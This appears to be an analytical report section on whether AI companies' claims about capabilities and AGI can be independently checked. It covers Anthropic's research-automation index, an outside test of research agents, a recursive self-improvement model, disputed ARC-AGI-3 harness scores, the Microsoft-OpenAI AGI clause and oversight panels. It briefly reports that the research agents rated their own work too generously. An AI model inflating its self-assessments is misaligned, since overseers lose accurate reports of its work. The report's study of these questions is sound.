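The tournament's next questions come due in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and domain experts put it at 9%. If he hasn't, their squared errors will be 0.0001 and 0.0081, a difference too small to show which group understood AI better. If he has, the errors will be 0.98 and 0.83, and both groups will have been badly wrong.

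## Can AI companies judge their own claims, and who can check them?

Most AI forecasters outside the industry work from published test scores. Researchers at AI companies also see unreleased systems, failed experiments and how their colleagues use AI, so they should be better judges of what it can do now. But their employers gain if investors, customers and governments believe that AI is advancing quickly, and outsiders often can't check what the companies say about their internal work.

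### What insiders know and what they gain

Access matters most for the claim that AI is speeding up AI research, because much of that research happens inside a few companies. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Only Anthropic could have counted this, but anyone can question whether it means eight times as much progress. It probably doesn't, because people at Anthropic now have trouble reviewing code as fast as its AI model, Claude, writes it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

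Companies also decide what outsiders can test. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, could not test Anthropic's strongest model because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. They noticed that OpenAI had advertised that its GPT-5.6 Sol model saved researchers several weeks by helping to train a smaller model, but had not mentioned this in the 81-page document describing the system.

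The companies have a lot of money at stake. Barfield points out in *Startups and academics clash* (2025) that predictions of imminent AGI help to justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computers and the energy to run them. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher in Darmstadt, told him that businesses had made big investments which "have to pay off". This financial interest is a reason to look for other evidence, as it is with the company-sponsored drug reports that Goldman cites, but it doesn't show that the predictions are wrong.

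Anthropic has made a prediction that people can check. According to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, it is the only AI company with an official AGI forecast. In March 2025 it told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with intellectual abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. The Redwood post is sceptical of this forecast. Anthropic was advising the government on AI policy at the time, so it had a reason to make powerful AI sound close, but it will also be publicly embarrassed if powerful AI doesn't arrive by then.

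Some company warnings seem to go against the company's interest. In June 2026 Anthropic called for a verifiable global mechanism to slow or temporarily pause development of the most advanced AI. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked in September for government regulation and a broader slowdown. A company that sells AI would normally lose money from a slowdown, so these statements are better evidence of what Anthropic believes than another prediction of success would be.

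Kersting is suspicious of such warnings too, because he thinks a company that calls its technology dangerous may be telling the public to depend on that company to control it. A global pause would also hurt Anthropic less than stopping alone, because its competitors would have to stop as well. The Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon gave up more when he resigned in September and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". His resignation is good evidence that he was sincere, but it doesn't show that he was right about AI.

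Other executives' views matched their interests more closely. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips AI developers use, argued that AI companies would pace themselves safely. OpenAI's Sam Altman took a similar position, although he too had urged a slower pace.

Critics also have interests. A professor who has spent years on other methods loses some standing if large language models turn out to be enough. Some members of Kirgis's team were already known for arguing that runaway self-improvement is unlikely to happen soon. They disclosed this and published their reviews and most of their records, so readers can check whether their expectations influenced the experiment's results.

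### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, for their work on neural networks. Their credentials alone give little reason to trust one of them over the others, yet they disagree publicly about AI. In early 2025 LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told AFP that scaling up large language models alone would not lead to human-level AI, while Hinton and Bengio were warning about the dangers of powerful AI.

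These positions conflict less than they seem to. LeCun argued that a particular method is not sufficient, while Hinton and Bengio discussed what would happen if some method worked. All three could be right. They do disagree about how urgent the danger is, but that depends on timing, politics and how people will use the technology. A prize for work on neural networks is little evidence of good judgement about those things. Hinton's forecast about radiologists, for example, was wrong.

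LeCun's statement also shows that the same words can deserve different weight at different times. When he made it, he worked for Meta, which was spending heavily on language models, so he had some reason to keep quiet. He has since left and founded a company that follows a different approach, which gives him a reason to say it. Hinton, by contrast, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI.

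LeCun had more support among academics than the fame of the other two might suggest. Barfield cites a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which more than three quarters of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. But "current approaches" meant those of early 2025 or before, and companies keep changing their methods. A company could reach AGI by adding something new without proving the respondents wrong.

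Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University told Barfield that the gap between academics and companies may come from career choices. Researchers who are optimistic about present techniques are more likely to join a company that is betting on them. If so, company researchers can be honest and still give a misleading picture of what AI experts think, and so can academics.

### How much of Anthropic's research does Claude lead?

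On 17 September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the index uses a scale developed by Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI has no part in a task, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3 ("collaborates"), AI does large chunks of the work under close direction. At AL4 ("leads"), it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

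By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, but Claude had not reached AL5 in any area that Anthropic measured.

The index is useful because nobody outside the company could have produced it. But Anthropic acknowledged that it used its own models to rate Claude's work. If those models always rate the work a little too highly, the 26% is too high, though the rise since February could still be real, provided the method stayed the same. The percentage also depends on what counts as one research task, just as Kurzweil's score depended on what counted as one prediction in his book.

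Even an accurate 26% would not show how much faster the research is going. If Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, the research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/(1 − 0.26)). The true figure could be higher, because Claude also helps with most of the other work. It could be lower if checking Claude's work takes up the time people save.

In an outside test, Kirgis and colleagues examined whether AI agents could do a whole piece of research. They gave agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of access to the model and further money for experiments. An author of each paper then graded the result as a conference reviewer would.

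The agents handled all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired broken computing environments, although nearly all the collaborators who made predictions had expected them to get stuck on errors they could not fix. But the graders rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with reasonable ideas, similar to those of the human researchers, but dropped them after small, unconvincing tests. One planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

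The agents also rated their own work too generously. They mostly gave a "weak reject" to papers that the human graders rejected outright, but they raised many of the same objections. This is some evidence that AI ratings of AI work can be slightly inflated and still informative. Anthropic's index uses different models to rate a different kind of work, though, so its error may be larger or smaller.

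The experiment has serious weaknesses as a check on the industry. Its sample was only two papers. The graders coauthored the study, knew that an AI had written what they were reading, and had already answered the same questions in their own way. Repeating one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, so the problem is less likely to be specific to Claude or the software around it.

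The results don't contradict Anthropic's index. The agents in the experiment were good at well-defined tasks, and a company can give an AI thousands of those while people decide which questions are worth asking. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much progress in AI depends on open-ended research. If most progress comes from improving things that a computer can score, the agents' poor judgement will matter less.

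**From help to acceleration.** Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask how much AI would have to help with AI research before progress kept speeding up without any more people or computing power. In their model, this happens if three numbers multiply to more than 1:

r × e × s > 1

Here r is the return to research, meaning how fast algorithms improve compared with how fast research effort grows. The number e is how much more productive research becomes when AI gets more capable, and s is how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve.

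They estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, so r is about 1. They take s to be about 6.5, with capability measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. The threshold for e is therefore 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would have to make AI research about 15% more productive. They roughly estimate the actual effect at 9%, which gives a product of about 0.6. They conclude that AI progress is probably not yet accelerating by itself, though the effect has been growing.

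This result depends heavily on numbers that only the companies know. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate in which algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If only that figure changed, r would be ln 10/ln 3, or 2.1, and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below their estimate of the actual effect. But research effort may have grown faster too, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI has said that the share of its research computing used for coding by AI grew a hundredfold in six months, but not how large that share is.

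The 9% figure also relies on self-reported productivity. In one survey, technical workers thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic reported a roughly fourfold gain for one of its models. Cunningham and colleagues say the sizes of these gains are hard to interpret. An outside check that uses the companies' figures is only partly independent of the companies, but economists can at least show whether the conclusion follows from those figures.

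For this reason they list the data they want AI companies to publish, mainly how quickly algorithms are improving, how companies divide research budgets between people, data and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. They also suggest easier checks, such as asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers or twice as much computing power. Anthropic's index covers only part of the list because it measures AI's share of the work, not its share of the advances.

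### One model, two scores

The argument about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was over ARC-AGI-3, a publicly documented test made up of turn-based puzzle games. The games have no instructions, so a player has to explore to find the rules and the goal. The test belongs to the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit. When Astra launched in September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two best scores for the model on the same unpublished games, 62.7% and 99.9%.

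The difference came from the harness, the software that controls a model's input and memory. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's model and lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condense long conversations to fit the model's input limit.

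| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The model scored higher at its lowest reasoning setting with the adapter than at its highest setting without it. Using the adapter also usually made the model much cheaper to run. Scoring 62.7% cost about $26,000, while scoring 99.9% cost about $19,000.

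OpenAI had already complained about the Standard harness in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explained that OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, lost its private reasoning after every move and had to work out the game again. The harness also discarded the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed both settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

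OpenAI gains from higher scores, but its argument is reasonable. People who play the games don't forget their plans after every move, and OpenAI's customers can use the same features. ARC Prize ran the Astra tests itself, so readers no longer have to rely on OpenAI for the size of the effect. ARC Prize also has good reasons for keeping the Standard harness. The harness allows a fair comparison between companies, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games by deciding for itself what to write down. ARC Prize now plans to publish both kinds of score.

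It is a mistake to compare scores from different harnesses. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many people, including The Next Web itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a huge improvement in a single generation. The article also mentions that Nvidia built a harness with which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2% to clearing every level, so Astra was not the only model to get a nearly perfect score with special software.

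The comparison with people also needs care. ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, while OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48% on the public ones. Both figures can be right, because the first means that people have solved every game, not that each person solves them all, and the scoring also penalises unnecessary moves.

ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of moves among those who finished it. With the adapter, Astra used fewer moves than this on 96% of levels. Because the baseline leaves out everyone who gave up, it is harder to beat than an average person would be. But it counts only moves, and Astra can do a lot of computing between them. ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 per game, and estimated that the energy their brains used would cost less than a tenth of a cent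 as electricity.

OpenAI and ARC Prize drew different conclusions. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch post, says the model "saturates" the benchmark, and The Next Web reports that OpenAI declared the AGI era based on the 99.9% score. A Chinese version of the post quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize as saying that Astra had in effect reached human parity on this test. But ARC Prize wrote that it was "not claiming that it is AGI", and its co-founder Mike Knoop said the evidence was lacking.

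Kamradt's praise and Knoop's caution are compatible. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and clear endings, unlike most human work. ARC Prize said when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not change its standard after Astra's result. However, because it designs tests, it has some interest in new ones being needed.

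Interpreting the score requires knowing what the harness stores, how ARC Prize built the human baseline and which kinds of ability the games leave out. Few psychologists or people who build language models are experts in both the harness and the human baseline. Results on other tests were less impressive. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, found at launch that Astra scored no higher than its predecessor on a broad index of abilities.

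Some of OpenAI's other published figures changed too. The Next Web reports that Fortune compared saved copies of the launch post and found that five results had changed after publication. The rate at which Astra made things up went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, criticised companies for rerunning tests under different conditions until the numbers improve. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, a company that supplies AI training data, thought such changes were normal in the last hours before a launch, and suggested that companies say what they changed. Readers could then decide for themselves without anyone having to prove bad faith.

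### The contract that depended on AGI

For several years, a large amount of money depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI, and under their agreement it would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. Willison (2026) traced the clause through the companies' statements and press reports in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

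The obvious definition of AGI was in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which requires AI to outperform people at most economically valuable work. This may be good enough for a mission statement, but a court would have had trouble deciding how much work counts as "most".

In December 2024 The Information reported that the companies had agreed on a financial test the year before. OpenAI would have achieved AGI once it had developed systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Because the systems only had to be able to generate these profits, someone might have to predict the profits before OpenAI earned them, rather than just check its accounts.

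It was also a poor test of intelligence. A company can earn enormous profits from a limited product that everyone needs, and a system as capable as any person might earn very little if competitors sold something just as good. The test's advantage was that neither company had to settle what intelligence is.

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft changed the process so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to resist, so a panel that both trusted could have been a real check.

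But outsiders had no way to assess the panel. Shortly after the announcement, The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* criticised the companies for not saying who would sit on it, what criteria it would use or how they defined AGI. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* reports that Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made clear in a joint podcast that they didn't share a definition or a timeline. Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" a few months earlier, and Nadella had dismissed companies' self-awarded AGI milestones as "nonsensical benchmark hacking".

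In February 2026 the companies said that the definition in their contract and the process for applying it had not changed. On 27 April they announced new terms: Microsoft's licence would last until 2032 but no longer be exclusive, and OpenAI would keep sharing revenue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and The Verge both took this to mean that the AGI clause was dead. In his history, Willison mentions no verdict from the panel and no publication of its members or criteria.

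### Who chooses the judges

Other organisations have said more about whom they chose. ARC Prize named four academics to oversee its testing: the psychologist Todd Gureckis and the computer scientists Guy Van den Broeck, Melanie Mitchell and Vishal Misra. Their job is to audit how it tests models on its hidden games and to help write guidance on fair testing, not to decide whether a high score amounts to AGI. Mitchell is a good choice because she has criticised how people interpret AI test scores and is unlikely to approve a careless test that flatters the companies.

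ARC Prize announced in the same statement that five AI companies were helping to pay for ARC-AGI-3. It says donations don't affect how it scores anyone's models. The panel is a sensible precaution against such influence, but ARC Prize chose its members, so a skeptical reader will want to see the panel disagree with ARC Prize at some point.

Governments have set up panels with a wider task. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, which began after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England and has about a hundred expert contributors. Some 30 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD nominated people to an advisory panel, but the writers controlled the content. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI. The Secretary-General recommends candidates after an open call and the Assembly appoints them, with no more than two from any country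 or institution.

| Body | Who chooses the judges | What they judge |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI's panel | The two companies | Whether OpenAI has reached AGI |
| ARC Prize's academic panel | ARC Prize | Whether its testing is fair |
| International AI Safety Report | The chair and participating governments | What existing evidence shows about AI's abilities and risks |
| UN scientific panel | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | What existing research shows about AI's effects |
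| Anthropic's planned evaluators | Anthropic, by the look of its plan | Its safety practices, incidents and internal measurements |

Limits on nationality and employer make it harder for one country or company to control a panel. But they select members for balance between governments, not for skill at interpreting benchmark results. Both official panels also mainly review what others have published. If a company keeps an important result secret, independent experts who read only published research will miss it, however many of them agree.

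Anthropic's plan for outside evaluators addresses this problem. The company had not yet carried out the plan when it published its index in September 2026, but it repeated that it would embed people from several organisations, with access to processes, systems and data comparable to that of employees. They would verify its safety practices, report incidents and monitor key measurements. The plan's success will depend partly on whether the evaluators can publish criticism without Anthropic's permission, and whether Anthropic can replace evaluators it dislikes.

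METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks of its own models. METR doubted the evidence from staff surveys because its earlier research had found that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. It also thought Anthropic's argument had missed the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. METR wrote one review of the report as it stood in April and another that accounted for the changes it expected Anthropic to make.
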